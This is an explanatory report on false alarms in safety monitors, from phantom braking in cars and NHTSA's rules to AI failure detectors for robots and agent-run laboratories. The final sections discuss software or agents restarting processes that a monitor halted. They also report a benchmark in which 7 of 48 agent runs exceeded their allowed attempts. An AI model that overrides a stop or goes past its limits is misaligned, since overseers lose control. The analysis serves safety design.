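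It also makes sense to hold a party liable for the threshold only if that party controls it. SimplyPrint's customers choose the sensitivity and decide whether an alarm sends a message, pauses the print or cancels it. The vendor could fairly be held liable for the quality of its scores and for its default settings, but not for a customer's decision to cancel expensive prints at very high sensitivity. In the $40,000 example, the integrator controlled the threshold, so the negotiated terms made it pay for setting the threshold wrong.

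## How regulators and courts have treated cars that brake without cause

The United States has collected complaints about unwanted braking in cars for years. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) monitors the road ahead and brakes if a crash seems imminent and the driver has not reacted. A false stop can cause a crash if the driver behind reacts too late.

### How a car decides to brake

The US road-safety regulator is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, a 2023 proposal, describes AEB as several sensors and subsystems that work together to detect an imminent crash. The sensors are usually a camera, a radar or both. The software picks out objects, estimates which of them lie in the car's path, and calculates how soon the car would hit them:

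time to collision = distance to the object / closing speed

As the time to impact gets short, the system warns the driver and then brakes. A car doing 80 km/h needs about 28 metres to stop if it brakes at 0.9 g (nine-tenths of the acceleration due to gravity). Without braking, it would cover that distance in 1.3 seconds, so braking has to begin at least 1.3 seconds before the expected impact. That leaves no time to ask a person to check a picture, and little time to wait for more frames.

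Metal reflects radar strongly, and many car radars are poor at measuring height, so an overpass, a road sign or a steel plate on the road can look like a stopped car. Designers can program the software to discount stationary objects, but then it may miss a car that has stopped. In camera images, the edge of a dark shadow can resemble the edge of an object.

### The Honda and Tesla investigations

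NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation began investigating Honda's automatic emergency braking on 21 February 2022. Its opening notice, *ODI Resume* (2022), lists 278 complaints and six crashes among about 1.7 million Accords and CR-Vs. In April 2024 NHTSA extended the investigation to about 3 million vehicles and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can demand a recall.

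By then NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints, of which 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. Carrier Management (2024) reported higher totals of 2,876 complaints, 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries, which seem to include reports made to Honda. Honda suggested that some customers did not understand the system's limitations. Many owners complained that dealers could not reproduce the braking or told them it was normal. NHTSA asked Honda for any logs of braking events that the cars had stored or transmitted. Such logs are probably the only way to settle these disputes.

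A second Honda analysis began in January 2025. It covers about 295,000 Insights and Passports, for which NHTSA counted three crashes and eight injuries.

NHTSA opened its investigation of unexpected braking in the Tesla Model 3 and Model Y on 16 February 2022. Its *ODI Resume* (2022) listed 354 complaints and no crashes. The agency closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to do anything. The closing notice, *ODI Resume* (2026), describes cars that typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. The braking came from cruise control and Tesla's driver-assistance software, which the notice distinguishes from automatic emergency braking. Drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator.

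| Vehicles | Complaints | Crashes | Injuries | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord and CR-V, about 3 million | 1,294 to NHTSA; 2,876 in the wider count | 31 alleged to NHTSA; 47 in the wider count | 50 complaints alleging injury; 93 incidents in the wider count | Apparently still open |
| Honda Insight and Passport, about 295,000 | 106 to NHTSA; 412 to Honda | 3 | 8 | Apparently still open |
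| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 695,000 | 1,182 to NHTSA; 25,731 to Tesla | 0 | 0 | Closed without action |

Tesla received about one complaint for every 27 cars, compared with roughly one for every 1,000 Accords and CR-Vs. Yet NHTSA closed the Tesla case because it saw little demonstrated hazard. The agency was judging the harm that false stops caused, and a car that slows briefly under cruise control does less harm than one that brakes hard. It added that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect.

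Complaint counts are also an unreliable guide to how often cars brake falsely. Tesla released two software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the braking, and NHTSA counted only 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates probably helped, but complaints had also risen around news reports and the opening of the investigation, so fading publicity may explain part of the later fall. Some behaviour in Tesla's data matched its switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

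### A recall and a "product update"

Tesla recalled about 11,700 cars in autumn 2021 (recall number 21V-846) because a test version of its driving software could trigger false collision warnings and emergency braking. A break in communication between two chips in the car's computer had made the software misjudge how fast other vehicles were moving. Tesla first switched off automatic emergency braking on affected cars, which ended the false stops at once but left drivers without that protection until Tesla fixed the communication fault with an over-the-air software update.

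Honda has responded with what it calls a product update, not a safety recall. American Honda's *Product Update* (2026), a bulletin to dealers dated 24 July, attributes unexpected deceleration to "software programming issues" and tells technicians to install new braking software, which takes about 18 minutes. The update covers 2018–20 Accords and 2017–19 CR-Vs, whereas NHTSA's investigation extends to 2022 models.

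The bulletin doesn't give error rates or explain how the new software decides when to brake, so owners can't tell whether Honda improved the detection or just raised the threshold for braking.

### The limit on false braking in FMVSS 127

In May 2024 NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which sets minimum performance for automatic emergency braking (AEB) in cars and light trucks. The current text, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, describes the standard's two tests for false activation in detail.

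In the first test, the car approaches a steel plate like those road crews lay over trenches, 2.4 metres wide and 3.7 metres long. In the second, it drives between two parked cars that are 4.5 metres apart. Both tests take place in daylight at 80 km/h. The car passes if any automatic braking adds less than 0.25 g of deceleration to the driver's own braking. Braking at 0.25 g for one second slows a car by about 9 km/h, so the standard allows a warning or light braking but not an emergency stop.

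Testers run each test with and without the driver braking. When the driver brakes, the pedal is set to slow the car at 0.4 g, and total deceleration must stay below 0.65 g. This checks that the system does not make a moderate stop violent.

The tests cover few of the conditions that owners complain about. Testers are not allowed to drive under bridges or overhead signs, in rain or fog, or towards a low sun, and neither test includes a shadow across the road. The standard sets no limit on how often a car may brake falsely in ordinary use. Each approach starts five seconds before the obstacle, or 111 metres away, so 100 approaches without a false stop would cover only about 11 km of road. By the rule of three, that result would still be compatible with the car stopping falsely at up to 3% of such plates.

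The final rule, published on GovInfo, discusses two alternatives to these tests. One would require carmakers to document how they guard against false activation, and the other would require cars to store data about it. The standard includes neither. Stored data would have helped most in disputes like Honda's, where dealers could not reproduce what owners described.

FMVSS 127 prohibits manufacturers from providing a control that leaves AEB unable to meet the standard, with a few exceptions, such as for towing, some off-road driving and police vehicles. The system must normally return to its default mode each time the driver starts the car. It must also alert the driver to a malfunction, including one caused only by a blocked sensor.

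### A deadline in dispute

The standard, FMVSS 127, currently applies to most vehicles built from 1 September 2029. Carmakers objected soon after it was published, and their trade association challenged it in court in January 2025. The association's president, John Bozzella, predicted that the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers" (quoted in Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026). The association also argued that the required systems would cause more rear-end collisions, according to Automotive Fleet. The court has put the case on hold while the government reviews the rule.

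On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for its automatic emergency braking mandate from 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that current systems struggle to avoid contact at high speed and in poor light. The agency is also asking for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. The proposal is not final, so the 2029 deadline still stands.

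*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the delay unnecessary and a danger to everyone on the road. NHTSA had estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. If that forecast is right, a two-year delay could lead to about 720 more deaths. But the forecast assumes that carmakers can meet the standard by 2029 without adding many false stops, which they dispute. Better data on false braking would help settle this.

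### Two trials in 2026

Honda owners brought a class action, Cadena v. American Honda, in 2018. By trial, the case concerned automatic emergency braking in 2017–19 CR-Vs and 2018–20 Accords, and the classes included more than 100,000 drivers in California and New York. They claimed that they had lost money by buying cars with a defective braking system, and did not sue over injuries in particular crashes.

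Law360's *Kathleen A. Cadena et al v. American Honda Motor Co., Inc* reports that Honda's lawyer told the jury the system was imperfect but not defective. Honda also pointed to the limitations listed in its owner's manuals. On 31 March 2026 the jury rejected the contract claims but could not agree on a claim under California consumer law, so Daily Journal's *Jury delivers partial verdict for Honda in braking defect class action* (2026) describes the case as partly unresolved. Less than four months later, Honda issued its software update for the same model years. The owners would surely have wanted to show the jury Honda's reference to programming issues, but the update does not prove that the jury was wrong, since a company can improve a product that was never legally defective.

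The second trial concerned a truck that had no automatic braking for pedestrians. In Burgess v. Daimler Truck North America, a woman's family argued that Daimler should have fitted this braking to the Freightliner Cascadia that killed her. On 13 May 2026, a jury in Washington State awarded about $5.5 million for her death and the family's losses. The jury assigned 85% of the fault to the driver and his employer, 15% to the woman and none to Daimler, according to Shook (2026), the law firm that defended the company.

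Neither jury made the manufacturer pay, although one case concerned braking without cause and the other a failure to brake. Two verdicts are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that a manufacturer can persuade a jury to accept an imperfect monitor, or even no monitor, when a driver remains responsible for the vehicle.

### How many crashes automatic braking prevents

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevents many more crashes than the complaints attribute to it. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, found that cars with AEB and a collision warning hit the car in front about 50% less often than cars without them. A 2025 study by a partnership of NHTSA and carmakers found a 49% reduction across more recent models.

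Cicchino also found that cars with AEB were about 20% more likely to be hit from behind. False braking may account for some of this increase, but justified emergency braking also gives the driver behind less time to react.

To compare the two effects, suppose that in a fleet of 3 million cars without AEB, five in every 1,000 cars hit the car in front each year and five are hit from behind. That is 15,000 crashes of each kind. At Cicchino's rates, AEB would prevent 7,500 of the first kind and add 3,000 of the second, leaving 4,500 fewer crashes a year. Even if the wider Honda count included only one in 20 crashes caused by false braking, its 47 crashes would represent 940 over several years.

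The balance should improve as more of the cars behind also have AEB. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that carmakers now fit it to nearly all new US vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds. But a large net benefit doesn't excuse a badly tuned system. A manufacturer has good reason to issue any software update that removes false stops without making the system miss more dangers.

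### What factories and laboratories can borrow

NHTSA's central collection of complaints would also work well for AI monitors. A workshop with one monitor can't tell whether a false stop is bad luck or a flaw in the model, but a vendor with thousands of customers can. Customers could require the vendor to publish false stops by model version, along with the number of jobs monitored and the damage done. Without the number of jobs, the figures wouldn't show how often false stops happen, which is also the weakness of NHTSA's complaint counts.

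A buyer can also copy the steel-plate test with harmless objects that resemble faults. For a print monitor, these might be a black gyroid infill, a reflective bed and a scrap of old filament beside the print. Like FMVSS 127, the test could permit a mild response, such as a message, but fail any monitor that pauses or cancels the job. The buyer should also test the monitor on ordinary jobs, because a vendor could tune its model to pass with the known test objects.

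No regulator will order a vendor to repair a monitor that protects only the product, such as a detector that spoils prints, so recall duties apply only if a contract imposes them. The contract can require the vendor to tell every customer about a known fault, correct it free of charge and report how the correction affects both false stops and missed failures. It should also let customers return to the previous version, since switching the monitor off, as Tesla did with automatic emergency braking (AEB), leaves them without protection.

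The strict limits on off switches make sense on public roads, where a driver who turns off automatic emergency braking endangers people who had no say in the decision. In factories and laboratories, such limits make sense only for monitors that protect people, such as one that prevents fires in a shared building.

Factories also have an advantage over carmakers because they can control what the camera sees and keep people away from the machine, whereas a car has to cope with whatever is on the road. But a driver can often undo a false stop by pressing the accelerator, while a cooled print or an interrupted reaction may be impossible to save. A false-stop rate that drivers would tolerate may therefore be far too high for a factory making expensive parts.

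## Monitors that interrupt robots and other AI systems

A driver can undo a false stop by pressing the accelerator, but when AI runs the process, another program may undo the stop, perhaps before anyone has read the alarm. AI also makes the process harder to monitor. A monitor can check a printer by comparing each layer with the planned one, but a robot with a learned controller may pick up the same cup differently each time, so the monitor has no reference picture.

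Many of these robots run on a vision-language-action model, the kind of controller that CIPHER uses for printing. A failure detector can monitor such a robot from outside, through cameras, or from inside, by reading the intermediate values the controller computes for each movement.

### Judging the robot from pictures

Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained Guardian, a vision-language model that compares pictures from before and after each step of a robot's task. Guardian writes out its reasoning and then classifies the step as a success or a failure. It also checks the robot's plan before the robot moves. After a "failure" verdict, the robot replans or repeats the step, up to three times.

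Recordings of robot failures are scarce, so Pacaud and colleagues made their own from successful runs. In simulation, for example, they kept the gripper from closing. With real recordings, they mostly kept the pictures and changed the written instruction so it no longer matched what the robot had done.

In tests, Guardian caught 76% of failed steps and wrongly flagged 9% of successful ones. It caught 96% of failures in which nothing had moved, but only 61% of those in which the right object ended up in the wrong place or state. If false alarms are independent from step to step, Guardian would flag at least one step in 38% of five-step tasks in which every step succeeded.

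Whether that matters depends on how often the robot fails. Pacaud and colleagues tested a real robot arm in 60 trials under normal conditions and 60 in which someone moved or swapped the objects.

| Monitor | Successes, normal conditions | Successes, objects moved or swapped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| The same model without failure training | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

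The untrained monitor helped a lot when most attempts were failing, but seems to have done harm in normal conditions. The drop from 34 to 28 is small enough to be chance. Pacaud and colleagues attribute the harm to the monitor being poor at telling success from failure. A false alarm makes the robot repeat a finished step, and a robot that tries to stack a cup it has already stacked may knock the stack over.

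Each check takes 4.3 seconds. A version that answers without writing out its reasoning takes 0.68 seconds and is only two percentage points less accurate on executed steps, so it would often be the better choice. Guardian's explanations are less helpful than they look, because an operator who reads only the explanation would have no way to notice that it describes the picture wrongly. In a review of 300 explanations, the verdict always matched the reasoning, but most errors began with a wrong description of the picture.

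*I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) focuses on robots that do something sensible but not what the instruction asked, such as turning a pink cube right instead of left. Its detector combines several frames of a run into one image and gives it to a vision-language model. Three small classifiers read different layers of that model, and their votes are counted with the model's own answer. All the votes depend on one model, so they probably share many errors.

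I-FailSense classified 91% of simulated runs correctly, and 74% of real-robot runs after its classifiers had been retrained on real recordings. The paper counts success as the positive class, so its recall is the share of good runs that the detector lets pass. Its precision and recall make it possible to work out both kinds of error:

| I-FailSense test | Good runs wrongly flagged | Failures caught |
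|---|---|---|
| Simulation, one camera view | 6% | 87% |
| Real robots, two views, classifiers retrained | 30% | 79% |
| Real robots, two views, no retraining | 68% | 92% |

The detector trained only in simulation caught the most failures on real robots, but it would have stopped two-thirds of successful runs. An accuracy of 74% likewise obscures a false-stop rate that few laboratories could accept. Grislain and colleagues also report that I-FailSense detected 89% of failures in a set of mostly dropped objects, bad grasps and similar errors. That set had no successful runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

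Pacaud and colleagues compared Guardian and I-FailSense on three sets of real-world recordings. The released version of I-FailSense judged 43% to 53% of executed steps correctly, and 55% to 76% after training on Guardian's data. Guardian judged 77% to 86% correctly. Pacaud and colleagues developed Guardian, but their comparison agrees with the weak real-robot results that Grislain and colleagues report for their own detector, I-FailSense.

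### Reading the controller from inside

Guardian checks each step after the robot has finished it, which is too late to prevent a dropped flask. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents VLA-TuG, a detector designed to raise the alarm earlier. It is a probe, a small neural network that takes the controller's internal activity as input.

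The controller turns two camera pictures and the instruction into long lists of numbers before choosing its next movements. VLA-TuG averages these into one list of 6,144 numbers, combines it with a memory of earlier steps and produces a failure score. This takes 0.12 milliseconds on a graphics card, compared with 54 milliseconds for the controller's calculation, so the score is ready before the robot carries out the movements. But the probe needs access to the controller's internals, which a vendor may not give, and a new version of the controller will probably require a new probe.

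To train the probe, Podolinsky and colleagues needed to know when each failure began. They defined this as the moment when the mistake becomes apparent or a human operator would take over. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, labeled that moment in the videos, so any errors it made affect the results.

They labelled every step before that moment as failing and left out all later steps. They reasoned that pictures of a cup already on the floor teach a probe to recognise past failures rather than coming ones. On skills that were not in the probe's training data, VLA-TuG scored 39 out of 100 on a measure of early detection. The same network scored 22 when the training labels covered whole failed runs, and 17 when they covered the steps from just before the failure to the end of the run.

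Labelling even the first steps as failing is risky because nothing may have gone wrong yet. The probe could learn to recognise tasks that usually fail instead of movements that are going wrong, which may partly explain why it scored 68 on familiar skills and only 39 on new ones.

In the larger of two sets of simulated tasks, VLA-TuG scored 39 on new skills and SAFE-LSTM, an earlier probe, scored 30, but the two tied on new tasks that resembled familiar ones. In the smaller set, VLA-TuG scored 48 to SAFE-LSTM's 35 with one robot controller, but 47 to 51 with another. On a real robot, VLA-TuG led by less than a point, and it lost that lead when Podolinsky and colleagues moved the failure times one second later.

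The probe also predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp or a wrong object. On new skills, its top three predictions included the right type 56% of the time, compared with 43% for random guessing. This is too inaccurate to choose a repair automatically, but it could help decide whether a person needs to come.

### What a bound on false alarms promises

Podolinsky and colleagues also set out to guarantee VLA-TuG's error rates. The user picks two limits, a highest false-alarm rate *α* and a lowest share *β* of failures that the probe must catch in time. A method called Learn-then-Test then looks for a threshold that satisfies:

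probability (false-alarm rate ≤ *α* and early catch rate ≥ *β*) ≥ 90%

The 90% refers to chance variation in the calibration sample. If many laboratories each calibrated the probe on their own recorded runs, at least nine in ten would get either a threshold that met both limits or no threshold. The guarantee covers long-run rates, so an operator can't use it to determine whether a particular alarm is false.

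The method tests many candidate thresholds, so it requires strong evidence for each. With 80 good runs and a 15% limit, a threshold passes only if it raised at most three false alarms (less than 4%). If no threshold passes, the method returns none, so a firm learns before installation that the monitor can't meet its requirements.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that if new runs were shuffled together with the calibration runs, no one could tell which were which. A new task, lamp or controller version breaks this assumption. The monitor's own interventions may break it too, because a robot that resumes after a correction can be in a position that no calibration run contained.

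Podolinsky and colleagues tested this case using 14 splits of simulated tasks into seen and unseen ones. On seen tasks, every certified threshold met both limits. The table gives the results on unseen tasks, with the false-alarm results of two older calibration methods in the last column.

| Limits (false alarms / early catches) | Runs with a certified threshold | False-alarm limit held | Catch limit held | False-alarm limit held, older methods |
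|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 15% / at least 15% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 2 and 4 of 14 |
| At most 20% / at least 35% | 7 of 14 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 3 and 3 of 14 |
| At most 30% / at least 45% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 0 and 1 of 14 |
| At most 50% / at least 65% | 10 of 14 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 and 0 of 14 |

According to the paper's summary, the bounds held in up to 86% of runs on unseen tasks, against at most 21% for the baselines. The 86% is six runs out of seven, which excludes another seven runs in which the method found no threshold, and it applies only to false alarms. One of the older methods also did better than 21%, with four runs out of 14 at the 15% limit. VLA-TuG still did better than the baselines, but by less than the two percentages suggest.

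Much of the advantage seems to come from a safety margin. At the 15% limit, VLA-TuG's false-alarm rate averaged 5.3% on seen tasks and 9.8% on unseen ones. One of the older methods, which aims close to the limit itself, went from 14.2% to 25.8%. Both rates nearly doubled, but VLA-TuG's started low enough to stay under 15%. The margin has a price in missed faults: on unseen tasks VLA-TuG caught 27% of failures in time and the older method 51%. (The averages cover different numbers of runs, so the comparison is rough.)

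A buyer should also check how strict the limits are. A device that raised an alarm on a random 15% of runs would satisfy the first row of the table. VLA-TuG did better than that, but a buyer couldn't tell from the guarantee alone. Podolinsky and colleagues also use the two limits to derive a minimum precision of 71% for the second row. It is that high because about 58% of the simulated runs failed. For a robot that fails 5% of the time, the same limits guarantee a precision of only about 8%.

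No one has yet tested these bounds on a physical robot. The real-robot data left only 12 to 14 successful runs for each calibration, which is too few to certify anything useful.

### When software restarts what a monitor stopped

*La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent that plans and supervises laboratory experiments. In one campaign, the agent directed a flow-chemistry robot through 23 valid experiments in just over five days. Ordinary software called RoBridge sits between the agent and the robot and checks every request. When an experiment crashes, RoBridge restarts the campaign unless the fault is bound to recur, as with an impossible recipe.

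RoBridge's automatic reconnection works well for a sensor that briefly drops out. But a separate camera monitor might detect a leak and halt a pump by cutting its connection to the control software. RoBridge would probably treat the lost connection as a passing fault, reconnect the pump and restart it. If the monitor then halted the pump again, the two systems could keep stopping and restarting it while the leak grew.

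RoBridge has a rule that would break this loop. If the same fault occurs twice in a row, it stops restarting and waits for a person. It identifies a fault by its type and the device or parameter involved, and ignores the wording of the error message, which includes volumes and times that change each time. It keeps the count on disk, so restarting the server doesn't clear it. Only a successful run or a person taking charge of the machine resets it.

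A count of identical faults can't catch a run that stops for a leak, then for foam, then for a leak again, so a laboratory also needs a cap on all restarts within a period such as a day. Ordinary code should enforce the cap, because agents may not keep to it. In a benchmark that gave agents exactly 60 attempts, including any restarts, seven of 48 runs did not keep to that number.

Calling a person after the second stop makes sense if a restart is harmless, because a repeated alarm can be much stronger evidence of a fault than a single one. Suppose 5% of runs have a lasting fault, and the monitor stops 90% of those runs and 10% of good ones. After one stop, the chance of a real fault is 32%. After a restart and a second stop, it is 81%, provided the monitor's errors are independent. But if a false alarm has an 80% chance of recurring, because the same reflection is still in the picture, the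 chance after two stops is only 35%. The software should therefore change the monitor's input before restarting, for example by switching on another lamp or using a second camera.

### Who has the last word

A simple rule is that a stop always beats a restart. It is the right rule for danger, but a laboratory that applied it to every alarm would lose whole nights to false stops. It is better to let the reason for the stop decide who may lift it:

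| Who stopped the process | Who may restart it |
|---|---|
| A safety function | A person at the machine, once the danger has passed |
| A person | That person, or someone who has taken over from them |
| A quality monitor | Software, once, if a restart is harmless and a separate check finds no fault; after that, a person |
| The agent running the job | The agent, within its restart limit |

The separate check should not come from the agent that runs the job. An agent that misread the scene when it chose a movement may misread it again when it reviews the alarm, and the two models may share errors even if they come from different companies. AEGIS, the pipette monitor, avoids a conflict between its two stages because the anomaly score can only trigger a review, and the language model decides whether to pause.

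The control software has to record these ranks. The service that stores Óptima's experimental plans has a "paused" status, which the agent's programs often set at the end of a session so that they can resume the campaign later. If a monitor used the same status, a program might resume a stopped process as a matter of routine. RoBridge's maintenance status is a better model, because only an operator can set or release it.

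Timing can also make a stop fail. When two updates to a campaign conflict, Óptima's planning service rejects the later one, and the sender has to try again. That protects the records, but if a monitor sent its stop through such a service, an agent's "resume" could arrive a moment earlier and the service would reject the stop. A stop command should go straight to the machine, with the record updated afterwards. For AI jobs that don't control a physical machine, OpenAI (2026) reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

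### What the software must save

A safe restart depends on who stopped the process and why, how many restarts the software has already tried, and what the machine had done before it stopped. The software can't reconstruct all of this from its own files, which may list a vial as full after someone has emptied it. If RoBridge's server stops working during a campaign, RoBridge marks the unfinished runs as failed instead of resuming them, and waits for a technician to confirm at the bench which vials are in place.

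The software should throw away some of what it has saved. The controllers in the VLA-TuG tests plan several movements at a time, up to 0.4 seconds ahead. If someone moves a cup during a pause, the remaining movements aim at the wrong place, so the robot should take new pictures and plan again.

The experimental data need the same care. In another of Óptima's campaigns, the agent was looking for a mixture of ethanol and detergent whose droplets would meet the surface at a particular angle, called the contact angle. After a lamp shifted slightly, the camera software twice failed to trace the droplet's outline. The campaign program recorded each failed measurement as 180°, the worst possible value, although both mixtures were close to the best ones found so far. It had earlier recorded an impossible mixture the same way, and the next eight suggestions all avoided high ethanol levels, where the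 best results later turned up.

The agent found the mistake when it reviewed the results. With the operator's approval, it removed the false values and changed the procedure so the program would retry a failed measurement up to twice, then leave the result blank. An experiment that a monitor stopped should also count as missing data until someone establishes that the mixture itself was at fault.
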